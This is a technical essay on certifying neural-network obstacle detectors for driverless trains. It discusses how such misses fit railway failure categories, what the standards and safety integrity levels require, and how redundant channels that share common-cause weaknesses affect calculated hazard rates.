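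One is traceability. An assessor can ask which requirement a line of conventional code serves. For the faulty line in the program with the lorry bug, the answer would be "ignore bridges", and a careful assessor might then ask what else is wider than the track. Nobody can trace a weight of 0.37 in the network's fourth layer this way, because training adjusted it together with all the others and it has no separate purpose to look up.

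Test coverage is also much less informative for a neural network. Testers of conventional software record which lines and branches their tests have run, because a line that has never run may do something nobody intended. For example, a conventional obstacle detector might contain a line that discards any object wider than the track, which would make it ignore lorries. If no test included such an object, the coverage report would show that the line had never run. A neural network's program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so it has no equivalent line to find. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input ran all of the code. A supplier could therefore reach full coverage with one picture of empty track and learn almost nothing about how the detector treats people.

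Human review is the remaining check. An experienced programmer can read conventional code and notice a wrong condition, but can't find a comparable error by reading a network's weights. Explanation methods help a little by, for example, highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. safe.trAIn counts such evaluations as evidence for addressing its explainability concern. However, they explain only the network's answers to pictures someone has examined, whereas a code review also covers inputs nobody has tried.

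Both papers note that testing with data sets can still support some of the verification that reviewers would otherwise do. Dmitriev and colleagues even conclude that a network can meet every objective of the aviation standards at Level D, the second lowest of five levels. They treat the trained network as a set of detailed software requirements, and DO-178C has no objectives for those at Level D. The network is no easier to read or trace, so the result depends on how little the standard requires at that level. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which attempts the same for Level C, finds no relevant coverage measure for its network.

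As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operating conditions into many small domains, such as a crouching person at dusk, in rain, between 50 and 100 metres away. Each domain gets its own requirement, its own check that the training data include it, and its own tests. A requirement to detect people becomes a long list of cases that an assessor can go through, although this approach does not measure how much of the network the tests have exercised.

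Five kinds of light, four of weather, six postures, four distances and five backgrounds make 2,400 domains. Showing a miss probability below 1% in each, at 95% confidence, takes about 300 approaches per domain without a miss, or 720,000 altogether. Developers could hardly stage so many on a test track, and simulating them again raises the unsolved problem that synthetic pictures differ from real ones.

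Thomas and Conrad expect measures of this kind to bring a network to roughly basic integrity, or perhaps the first level above it. They rely on the design of the surrounding system to handle the remaining errors.

### Four challenges in the draft amendment to EN 50716

The committee responsible for the railway software standard is no more optimistic. In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 that adds guidance on machine learning without changing the technical requirements. Under the draft, building the model and programming the training algorithm count as conventional software engineering, and developers must follow the usual rules if the function has a SIL. They must still apply the established techniques to the trained software, but will have to supplement them. The draft lists four challenges and states that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing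 techniques or those under development.

The challenge closest to safe.trAIn's work is obtaining complete and accurate training data. The data must include enough cases that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent. Another challenge is verifying the trained software. Testers cannot analyse its structure, so they cannot know what their tests cover, and they cannot make up for this with static analysis, which means examining a program without running it.

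Validation is also difficult, because developers use machine learning to generalise to situations they did not define beforehand, and then have to check whether it has learned the correct function. If most of the people in the training pictures were track workers, the network may have learned to detect orange vests instead of people. It would still do well in any test that used pictures from the same source.

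The last challenge in the draft covers adversarial attacks and missing causality. An attacker may be able to change a network's output by slightly altering the image. safe.trAIn excluded such attacks from its example because it judged them very unlikely in its risk analysis. That reason does not apply to missing causality, because a network that relies on orange vests to recognise people can miss a person in a grey coat without any attack.

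Assessors also cannot rely on process rigour alone to judge whether the requirement for complete data is met. "Sufficiently unlikely" refers to a probability, and CENELEC adds that the value of the training data depends on their statistical correlation with reality. An assessor can check that developers followed a data-collection plan, but needs some estimate of frequency to decide whether they collected enough data.

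### The errors that remain

Leaving conventional software out of the failure calculation means assuming that good process makes its remaining errors negligible. Zeller and colleagues express this assumption when they describe traditional software as correct in every corner case and contrast it with networks trained on data that cannot cover them all. The lorry bug shows that they overstate the correctness of traditional software. Still, a careful programmer can hope to release a program with no hazardous errors, whereas a network's developers know roughly how many it makes.

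Suppose the obstacle detector meets all its verifiable requirements and still has the 1% miss probability of the earlier examples, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. Its hardware fails dangerously 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If the supplier classifies the misses as systematic and so gives them no number, the safety case will show only the hardware's 10⁻⁸, about one five-hundredth of the true rate. This understatement is the strongest reason not to leave misclassifications to process rigour, and it holds even if they are all systematic.

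safe.trAIn does not claim that process is enough. Schnitzer and colleagues state that dealing with the concerns does not yield an estimate of the probability of harm, and they regard their method as one part of a larger safety case. According to Thomas and Conrad, the project's argument also relies on redundancy, testing and monitoring in operation, and it includes a numerical target for misses.

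Defenders of the systematic reading can also answer that it allows measurement. IEC 61508 defines software safety integrity as a probability, and several of safe.trAIn's requirements involve measurement. Its robustness requirement sets a minimum performance for every listed condition, including bad light, bad weather, dirt on the lens and partly hidden objects. The detector that misses 80% of obstacles in low sun would fail such a requirement, though its overall miss probability is only 1%. The developers would then look for the cause, perhaps too few low-sun pictures in the training data, and retrain.

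Treating machine-learning errors as systematic faults works only if the measured error rate also enters the hazard calculation. A pass/fail requirement discards most of the information in a measurement. For example, detectors that miss 0.2% and 0.9% of obstacles both pass a limit of 1%, although the second misses more than four times as many. Zeller and colleagues already use a fault tree that includes performance deficiencies alongside component faults. A supplier can enter the misses there and still call them systematic.

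Process rigour still matters once the measured error rate is in the calculation, because the rate's accuracy depends on the test. In the earlier acceptance test, the network missed 80 of 10,000 people, or 0.8%. If the annotators had overlooked another 100 people in dark clothing and labelled those scenes as clear track, the network would probably have struggled with the same scenes. If it had missed 60 of these people, the test would have recorded 60 correct answers and counted the 40 detections as false alarms. The true result would have been 140 misses among 10,100 people, or about 1.4%, and the developers would have discovered this only by checking the labels.

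## Is a third category of failure needed?

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, already lists output insufficiencies (poor answers) separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. If railways used the same list, a worn-out memory cell would cause a random hardware error, the lorry bug would be a systematic error, and failing to detect the person crouching at dusk would be an output insufficiency.

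### Functions that work as designed but not well enough

An earlier road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the revision of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, between 2016 and 2018. ISO 26262 concentrates on failures, but the engineers revising it realised that a car could violate a safety goal even when none of its systems had failed, because a function might not cope with certain conditions. A separate group then wrote ISO 21448 to cover such cases.

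ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. If a train's detector misses a person crouching at dusk, that situation is an unknown unsafe one until someone discovers the weakness, when it becomes a known unsafe one. Developers try to reduce the share of unsafe situations while keeping the function reasonably available, so a detector that stops every train would not be acceptable.

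*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) breaks such a failure into steps. Too few training pictures of crouching people might leave the network with an insufficiency. A triggering condition, such as a person crouching at dusk, exposes the insufficiency, and the network gives a wrong output. The output becomes dangerous only if later checks fail to catch it. Burton leaves it to the existing standards to cover hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the network.

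None of these steps requires a fault, which is the best argument for bringing the idea to railways. A network that stays within its 1% limit may have no fault under the railway definition, but it can still have an insufficiency, and the assessor can record the miss under that category.

The boundary with systematic errors is harder to draw. Delseny and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 covers limits in what a function was intended to do, while ISO 26262 covers failures in how developers implemented it. If a programmer mistakenly writes a line of code that discards anything wider than the track, missing the lorry is a systematic error. If the specification required that line of code, the program works as designed and the same miss is an insufficiency. A supplier could then reclassify a bug as an insufficiency by rewriting the specification. The railway standards avoid this problem because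 they classify mistakes in the specification as systematic too.

### A number and a process

According to Burton, ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal. Burton writes the criterion as a conditional probability:

P(output meets its guarantees | input meets the assumptions) ≥ AC

AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantee is met. If the guarantee is that the detector reports an obstacle in time, an AC of 99% allows a miss probability of at most 1% in the encounters that the assumptions cover.

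The assumptions can change the result considerably. In the low-sun example, the detector misses 1% of all obstacles on the first line, but the figure falls to 0.2% if the supplier assumes that the sun is never low. This assumption makes the trains safer only if the operator stops relying on the detector in low sun. Burton therefore asks for a separate argument that the assumptions hold in operation.

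The guarantees can also cover how the errors are distributed. They might limit the number of wrong answers in a row, or require the network to make errors equally often for different kinds of input. The second requirement would reject a detector that misses every wheelchair user but meets a 1% limit on its average error rate.

Burton supplements the measured failure rate with other evidence. The rate is only an approximation, because nobody knows the exact distribution of inputs in a complex environment, and a lower target requires a more precise estimate. Developers also test for particular weaknesses and examine how well later checks stop wrong outputs. If the combined evidence is unconvincing, they improve the system and try again, or restrict where it may operate. A failure category based on this approach would need both a numerical target and a process for gathering and acting on the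 evidence.

German work on the subject is less settled. Engineers associate the term "uncertainty-related failures" with VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German rule for autonomous and cognitive systems. A supplier who wants to use the term in a safety case should first establish which errors it covers and what unit to count them in. Braband and Schäbe found no precise definition of the proposed λ_AI, and renaming the errors would not provide one.

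Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) report in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that a working group at DKE, the German electrotechnical standards body, divides the problem by source into the choice of learning method, the training data and the way the system reaches a decision. Each could have its own rules, but the group has yet to work out how suppliers would establish the necessary properties.

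### Two failure classes and three technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international guidance on the subject, does not define a third class of failure. It keeps the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure and extends the measures against such failures to suit artificial intelligence. It was published in January 2024, and India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

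Some passages in TR 5469 go beyond the two existing classes, random and systematic failure. The report notes that learned models are often deterministic, although their outputs seem probabilistic in a complex environment. It describes the result as "a new type of uncertainty" that current functional-safety assessments do not cover. It also mentions additional types of failure specific to artificial intelligence but does not define them.

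TR 5469 suggests evaluating this uncertainty statistically. A supplier can calculate a confidence limit on the error for a given distribution of inputs, though not an absolute maximum. It also suggests including rare, severe events more often than they really occur, in proportion to their risk. Developers then have to weight the results by real frequencies, as with the low-sun tests.

TR 5469 does have three classes, but they classify technologies by the methods available for assuring them:

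| Technology class | Can developers show that it is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional-safety standards |
| II | Yes, if they add further methods to the existing standards |
| III | No suitable set of methods was known in 2024 |

One product can have components in more than one class. The obstacle detector's low-level program libraries would be Class I, while its network would more likely be Class II or III. This division resembles Braband and Schäbe's two-part safety case. An assessor can use the classes to find which methods are available for each part, but not to decide which category of failure a missed person belongs to.

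TR 5469 also reports that the entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508 is under review for future editions. The entry's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which supports Braband and Schäbe's view that the entry never concerned a network performing the safety function itself. Klüver and colleagues read the 2010 edition more broadly, as advising against artificial intelligence even for diagnostics. They expect the next edition to be more permissive, or at least to include hints on how to qualify such systems. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the intended successor to TR 5469.

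### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises how TR 5469 describes the structure of an AI system. In the wording he quotes, a model holds knowledge about the application, and an algorithm uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that answers the algorithm's questions.

Ladkin argues that this description does not fit adaptive control. In NASA's experiments with a modified F-15, a neural network helped the pilot fly normally after some control surfaces became unusable. The network was part of the controller, which sent commands to the aircraft instead of making predictions. Ladkin also finds it implausible that existing principles could assure such a controller as if it were an ordinary software library. He adds that TR 5469 does not define "model" or "algorithm".

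The published text addresses part of this criticism. It defines "AI model" and, unlike the wording Ladkin quotes, divides the system into a model and its parameters. It still has no general definition of "algorithm". Ladkin's objection about predictions is also weaker than he suggests because, as he acknowledges, the passage gives prediction only as an example of an output.

The oracle comparison suits the obstacle detector better than it suits the F-15. The braking program queries the network about whether the track is clear, and the network returns an answer. For systems of this kind, Ladkin wants to know which queries the rest of the system makes, and whether the supplier can argue that the model's answers are accurate. He accepts that a model can be accurate even when its subject is vague, such as "an obstacle on the track". This approach needs no third class of failure, but Ladkin leaves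 open how to turn accuracy into a measure of risk, which he calls the big question.

### Bias and variance

Delseny and colleagues, a group that included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, argued that learned models have both random and systematic errors. They wanted new standards because the existing software standards address only systematic errors. They presented this part of their work as preliminary.

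The argument starts from measurement, where a random error varies between repeated measurements and a systematic error stays the same. Delseny and colleagues connect random error with variance in machine learning, and systematic error with bias. Variance is how much a model's answer changes when developers train it on different samples of data. Bias is the error that remains in the average answer over many training runs.

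For example, suppose developers train five networks to estimate the distance to an obstacle. Each network learns from a different sample of pictures. They then show all five the same new picture of an obstacle 100 metres away, and the networks answer 106, 108, 110, 112 and 114 metres. The average is 110 metres, so the bias is 10 metres. The average squared error separates into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance = 10² + 8 = 108.

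(With noisy measurements of the true distance, there would be a third term for the noise.)

Once the developers install and freeze the network that gave 106 metres, it will give 106 metres for that picture every time, on every train. Because there is no variance after training, the installed network's error is systematic by the test of repeated measurement that Delseny and colleagues themselves use.

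ISO 26262 defines random hardware failures as those that occur unpredictably during the life of a piece of hardware. Delseny and colleagues replace "failure" with "error" to keep their terms consistent, so "random error" covers both a chip that breaks in service and an estimate that varies between training runs. This makes the difference between the two easy to overlook.

TR 5469 gives a similar example when it explains why developers describe a network's performance statistically. Cross-validation, which trains a model several times on different parts of the data, can produce a different score each time. These scores also come from different trained networks, not from one frozen network in service.

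The order of the training pictures can affect a network's decisions. Ladkin would like a network to make the same decisions whatever the order, and he cites research that found networks in public use that do not. Removing this dependence would make training more repeatable, but it would not necessarily prevent any misses.

Bias and variance are more useful for deciding what to repair. If developers retrain the network ten times and all ten versions miss the person, they should suspect the type of model, the labels or a gap in the kind of data they collect. If only three versions miss the person, collecting more data of the same kind may help, or developers could average the answers of several networks. Averaging reduces variance but not bias. In the distance example, the average of the five answers is still 10 metres too far.

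### Comparing the error rate with the tolerable rate

Delseny and colleagues mainly recommend that the specification include an acceptable error rate for the model, as it would for a hardware component. This recommendation doesn't depend on calling any of these errors random. They then distinguish three cases, which the table applies to the detector with 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour.

| Model's error rate | What the supplier should do | Tolerable rate that would put the detector in this case |
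|---|---|---|
| Well above the tolerable rate | Add an independent safeguard, because stricter development will not solve the problem | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| About the same size | Control the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults together | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Well below the tolerable rate | Apply the existing development standards | 10⁻³ per hour |

The same neural network needs different treatment on different railways, even though it fails to detect people for the same reasons on all of them. A failure class based only on the cause of an error could not distinguish these cases. Whatever the class is called, the supplier needs to know the error rate and the tolerable rate.

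### What a third class would change

Under IEC 61508, a third category would mostly rename misses that already count as systematic failures and that suppliers are free to measure. The practical change would come from requiring suppliers to measure these misses and include them in the failure calculation, which they can now avoid by calling the misses systematic.

The case for a new class is stronger under the railway definitions, because a miss may involve no fault to classify. The proposals differ in how much they would add:

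| Source | Third class of failure? | Number | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, as Burton describes it | Yes, functional insufficiencies | Acceptance criterion for each safety goal | Several kinds of evidence, gathered in repeated cycles |
| TR 5469 | Not defined | Statistical evaluation suggested | Extended measures against systematic failures |
| Delseny and colleagues | No, a mixture of random and systematic errors | Acceptable error rate in the specification | New standards, still to be written |

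A new class could also make a railway less safe if it came with its own allowance. Suppose the duty holder tolerates 10⁻⁵ unsafe failures per hour, and hardware failures already reach that rate. If the supplier could claim another 10⁻⁵ per hour for insufficiencies, trains would fail to stop at twice the rate the duty holder had accepted. A railway rule would therefore have to set one tolerable rate for all three classes combined.

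No railway standard appears to have adopted a third category. The 2024 draft of EN 50129 uses only random and systematic faults, and CENELEC's 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716 adds only guidance. A supplier who classes errors as "output insufficiencies", a term from the road-vehicle standards, must therefore explain to the railway assessor how they count towards the tolerable functional failure rate.

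## Does adding a second channel help?

A supplier whose detector misses 1% of obstacles might add a second one and have the train brake when either reports an obstacle. The train then fails to brake only if both miss. If the misses are independent, the supplier can multiply the two probabilities and claim a miss rate of 0.01%. If the train encounters one obstacle every 2,000 hours, the claimed rate drops from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ misses per hour, or from the SIL 1 band to the SIL 3 band. This calculation depends heavily on whether the misses count as random or systematic, because engineers routinely treat random failures in separate channels as independent, whereas two copies of a program with the same bug fail together.

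### How two-channel hardware reaches low rates

Suppose two computers compare results, and each develops dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. When they disagree, the train stops within a time T of the first fault. The pair is dangerous only if the second computer also fails within that time. Either computer may fail first, so

dangerous rate = 2 × (10⁻⁵)² × T.

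If T is one hour, the rate is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is better than SIL 4 requires, and if T is one second, it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour.

Much of this gain comes from finding the first fault quickly, which doesn't work for a network's misses. A dead memory cell can make the channels disagree during ordinary operation. But a network's tendency to miss people crouching at dusk shows up only when the train meets such a person, and the other channel then has to detect the person immediately. For misses, the supplier can therefore multiply only the channels' per-encounter probabilities.

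Both multiplications are valid only if the channels are independent. The mandatory Annex B in the 2024 draft of EN 50129 covers managing faults in safety-related functions. It addresses how to combine two independent items and what makes them independent, and it addresses defences against systematic faults separately. CENELEC defines common-cause failures as failures of items "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another" that result from a single cause. Before multiplying, a supplier therefore has to rule out single causes that could make both channels fail.

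For hardware, the benefit of a second channel depends mostly on how well it is separated from the first. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, a study led from the University of Bremen, gives a typical argument. The two channels have different cameras and separate processor boards, power supplies and wiring, with no communication link between them. These measures protect against a short circuit or power failure spreading from one channel to the other, but not against both networks having learned the same weakness.

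The Bremen study also reads Annex B as allowing redundancy to make a design fail-safe only against random hardware faults. On that reading, a supplier can multiply the two channels' miss probabilities only if it classifies the misses as random rather than systematic, but the classification doesn't change how often both channels miss the same person.

### The low-sun example with two channels

Suppose the supplier adds a second channel to the detector in the low-sun example. The new channel has the same miss probabilities as the first, and the two channels' misses are independent within each kind of light.

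| Condition | Share of encounters | One channel misses | Both miss | Contribution to joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 99% | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| Low sun | 1% | 80% | 64% | 0.64% |
| All encounters | | 1.0% | | 0.64% |

Both channels miss the same obstacle 0.64% of the time, about 64 times the 0.01% that the supplier gets by multiplying their average miss rates. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in low sun, when both channels perform poorly.

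| Relation between the channels | Both miss | Misses per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in all encounters | 0.01% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| Independent within each kind of light | 0.64% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Same network, same image | 1.0% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

In the last case, the second computer still protects against a failed chip, but it doesn't prevent a single miss.

Hardware engineers usually allow for shared causes with a β-factor, the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channels. IEC 61508 gives a method for estimating β, which is typically a few per cent for hardware. In the low-sun example β is 64%, so a supplier who used a typical hardware value would greatly underestimate the joint misses.

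A different kind of second channel could help much more. If it missed 1% of obstacles in any light, the two channels together would miss only 0.01%, provided they shared no other weakness. Its average miss probability would be the same as before, but it would still detect 99% of obstacles in low sun.

### Why separately developed programs fail together

Long before neural networks, software engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams to the same specification would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this is unlikely.

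They consider all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. A program chosen at random therefore fails on x with probability θ(x), and two programs chosen independently both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

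The first term comes from simple multiplication. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in service are equally hard. In the low-sun example, the variance is 0.63%, which accounts for nearly all the joint misses.

The formula also shows that 0.64% may be too low. Some obstacles are harder to detect in low sun than others. A child in grey, for example, stands out less than a track worker in an orange vest. If the same obstacles are hard for both channels, the share of low-sun obstacles that both miss will be higher than 64%, and at worst 80%.

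The formula gives an average over many randomly chosen pairs, so a particular pair may fail together less often. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. A supplier can look for such a pair, but needs test results for that pair to claim the benefit.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice, so they calculated with invented distributions. In one, almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Taking a majority vote among five programs reduces the failure probability about a hundredfold. If the programs failed independently, the vote would reduce it more than 100,000-fold, and five programs would be enough to bring it below one in a billion, instead of the 17 needed with this distribution.

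Majority voting can increase errors on inputs that more than half of the programs get wrong. Three detectors that each miss 80% of obstacles in low sun would miss about 90% of them by majority vote. An obstacle detector should therefore stop the train when any channel reports an obstacle, although each added channel then adds false alarms.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, which was for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

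The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program failed 97 times, and in 94 of those cases a program from the other university failed too.

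Some of the shared faults came from programmers misunderstanding the same thing. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson warn that their result covers only one problem, and they don't conclude that multiple programs are useless.

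Separately trained networks can also fail together for other reasons. Two teams may train on the same public pictures, or follow labelling guidelines with the same omission. Even with entirely separate data, both networks will probably be worse at detecting a person in dark clothing at dusk than one in daylight.

Comparing the outputs of two channels in service doesn't reveal these shared misses. Knight and Leveson describe how Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red when the results differed. This protects against a fault in either program unless both give the same wrong answer. In the low-sun example, a log of disagreements would record the roughly 0.7% of encounters in which exactly one channel misses the obstacle, but it would omit the only dangerous encounters, the 0.64% in which both miss it.

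### The Bremen obstacle detector

The Bremen study multiplies failure probabilities in a complete design for driverless freight trains. The design has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and another that uses conventional image processing without machine learning. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so it runs on towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or if voting equipment fails.

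To estimate a network's remaining error, the study proposes dividing the pictures it recognises as obstacles into classes. Two pictures belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's answer along the way. For the conventional channel, a class consists of the pictures that take the same path through the program.

Testers then draw random obstacle pictures from a large database until they have seen every class at least once. Working out how many pictures this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem. With 1,000 equally common classes, the average is about 7,500. The testers then suppose there is one more class, of obstacles the network doesn't recognise, and keep drawing until they would almost certainly have seen it. If it never appears, they conclude with a chosen confidence that the network has no such gap.

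The study presents this approach as more promising than counting misses, but the testers still have to draw enough pictures to include an example of the supposed extra class. If that class makes up one in 10,000 obstacles, they need at least 30,000 pictures for 95% confidence, the same number that the usual rule for failure-free records requires. The classes can show how widely the tests have exercised the network, but they don't reduce the number of tests needed.

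The study reports no results from such a test. Its calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, citing published reports that neither kind of channel was likely to miss fewer than 2%. The test would very probably find a gap in a channel that misses 4% within the first 100 pictures.

With independent channels, one module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, of obstacles. The study assumes that the train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day, which gives

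(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

(For a single module, the study prints a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip doesn't affect the final result.)

The study compares this rate with a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which it associates with SIL 3. It treats this limit as strict enough because a freight train carries fewer people than a passenger train. The calculated rate is almost 300 times lower than the limit.

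Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeat the claim that a fused detector can meet the SIL 3 rate. They add a statistical method for setting an upper confidence limit on a trained network's remaining error. This makes the 4% easier to defend, but the fused detector's error rate also depends on how often its channels miss the same obstacle.

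### How the study argues for independence

According to the Bremen study, fog, snow and sandstorms can blind all the cameras at once, but at least one channel in a module should detect this and trigger an emergency stop. A channel could do so, for example, when successive images are identical and show no shapes. The study's argument therefore requires the channels to be independent only while the cameras appear to be working normally. The check does not help with a person crouching at dusk, because the camera records them sharply and has no fault to report.

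The study proposes a statistical test for the remaining encounters. An existing algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's answer. Testers compare the two sets of pixels over many pictures with a chi-square test, a standard check for whether two quantities vary together. If the sets are related, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. If they are unrelated, the study concludes that the channels' misses are independent too.

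Two channels that rely on different pixels can still fail together. One might recognise people by their heads and the other by their legs, and a low sun could wash out both. A test that requires the pixel sets to be unrelated might also reject good detectors. Two channels that correctly base their answers on the person will both select pixels where the person is, so their pixel sets will be related even if they never miss the same obstacle.

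Counting joint misses would be more direct. If each channel in a module misses 4% of obstacles, and the misses are independent, about 16 in every 10,000 obstacles should get past both channels. If 300 do, the testers can't multiply the two miss rates to get the joint rate.

### What happens if independence fails

The table uses the study's 4% miss probability and two encounters a day, but varies how the two channels' misses are related. In the low-sun row, each channel misses 80% of obstacles in the 1% of encounters with low sun and about 3.2% in the rest, so it still misses 4% on average.

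| Relation between the six channels | All six miss, per encounter | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One in 33,000 of each channel's misses common to all | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Three identical modules, with independent channels inside each | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent within each kind of light | 0.26% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every miss common to all | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

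The last three rates are too high for any SIL. The low-sun rate is about 2,200 times the study's target, even though each channel is as accurate on average as the study assumes. The design can tolerate very little dependence. If only one in 33,000 of a channel's misses is common to all six, as in the second row, those misses alone use up the whole tolerable rate.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Common causes of failure* explains that the reliability standard ISO 12489 makes the same point about hardware. In theory, the failure probability of N redundant devices is pᴺ, but in practice engineers can't reduce it indefinitely by adding devices. In the low-sun row, a fourth module would lower the hazard rate only from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, whereas the pᴺ formula would give a further 625-fold reduction.

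A supplier could avoid the assumption by testing all six channels together. To show with 95% confidence that they jointly miss no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million, testers would need 2.5 million representative encounters without a joint miss. A fleet of 100 trains, each with two encounters a day, would take about 34 years to collect them.

The Bremen study calls the network's errors systematic, though it multiplies their probabilities. Given its reading of EN 50129, it concludes that a supplier can't certify the detector under the existing railway standards alone. It proposes also using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows a failure model to include systematic errors from imperfect learning. The supplier could then include the misses in the failure model, but would still have to show that the channels rarely miss the same obstacle.

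## What safety integrity level can be claimed for a function that uses a learned component?

"SIL 3" can mean either the level a function needs, which depends on the risk, or the level a supplier has demonstrated, which depends on the evidence. The Bremen study can therefore compare its obstacle detector with a SIL 3 rate and still conclude that a supplier can't certify the design under the railway standards alone.

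In their 2020 paper, Braband and Schäbe treated the control system as a black box when determining the required safety integrity level (SIL). The risk analysis is the same whether the box contains relays, conventional code or a neural network, although the rules for assessing the contents may differ. In 2022, they added that a supplier who uses artificial intelligence for a function with a SIL must still demonstrate that SIL.

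A supplier therefore can't use the difficulty of assessing networks as a reason to ask for a lower level. A duty holder who wants a lower requirement has to reduce the risk, for example by fencing the line or slowing the trains. Braband and Schäbe think an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it.

### Targets proposed for driverless trains

European rules offer three ways to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Thomas and Conrad find problems with two of them. One is to follow an accepted code of practice, but none exists for safety-critical machine learning. Another is to match a similar system already in use. Driverless metros are a poor match because they run in a protected environment. Human drivers are another possible comparison, but nobody has settled how well they perform. Simply assuming that a driver makes one error per 1,000 hours would set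 a fairly demanding target for a detector. But a 2024 analysis found that drivers can prevent only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time.

The remaining way to set a target is to estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues did this in 2023 for selected automated driving functions and obtained targets of SIL 1 to SIL 2, with SIL 3 in exceptional cases. The safe.trAIn project extended that work and considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. Other analyses reach partly different results, so neither target is an agreed requirement for driverless trains.

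The 1% target is not a railway SIL, because it limits misses per encounter, whereas the railway table lists failures per hour. On the IEC 61508 scale for functions that act on demand, 1% is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, but that scale doesn't apply to a train that meets obstacles as often as in the earlier examples. The target also doesn't cover the development process, for which every SIL sets requirements.

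### What the software standards allow

IEC 61508 and EN 50716 both have an entry that discourages artificial intelligence, but the two entries cover different things.

| Entry | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, Table A.2: artificial intelligence for fault correction | No such grade | Not discouraged | Not recommended |
| EN 50716, Table A.3: artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation either way | Not recommended | Not recommended |

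Part 7 of IEC 61508 explains the first entry. In the passage that Braband and Schäbe quote, artificial intelligence helps to forecast and correct faults, using rules that developers can derive directly from the specifications and check against them. This describes a program that reasons from written rules about the condition of a control system. The obstacle detector's network has no written rules, and its task is to find people on the line. The next entry discourages dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. A frozen network does not do this. Braband and Schäbe think the standard discourages both techniques because they would make a control system unpredictable.

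Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, also connect the entry with fault correction, but they believe more broadly that current functional-safety standards rule out any design with an explicit probability of failing to meet its safety requirements. On that view, the detector's 1% allowance would be unacceptable regardless of the table entry. This seems too strict, because IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs satisfactorily.

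The fault-correction argument doesn't work for EN 50716, because row 13 of its table covers artificial intelligence and machine learning in general. The "not recommended" rating is weaker than a ban, though. Under CENELEC's rules, a supplier who uses a technique with that rating must explain why in the software quality assurance plan or in a document that the plan refers to.

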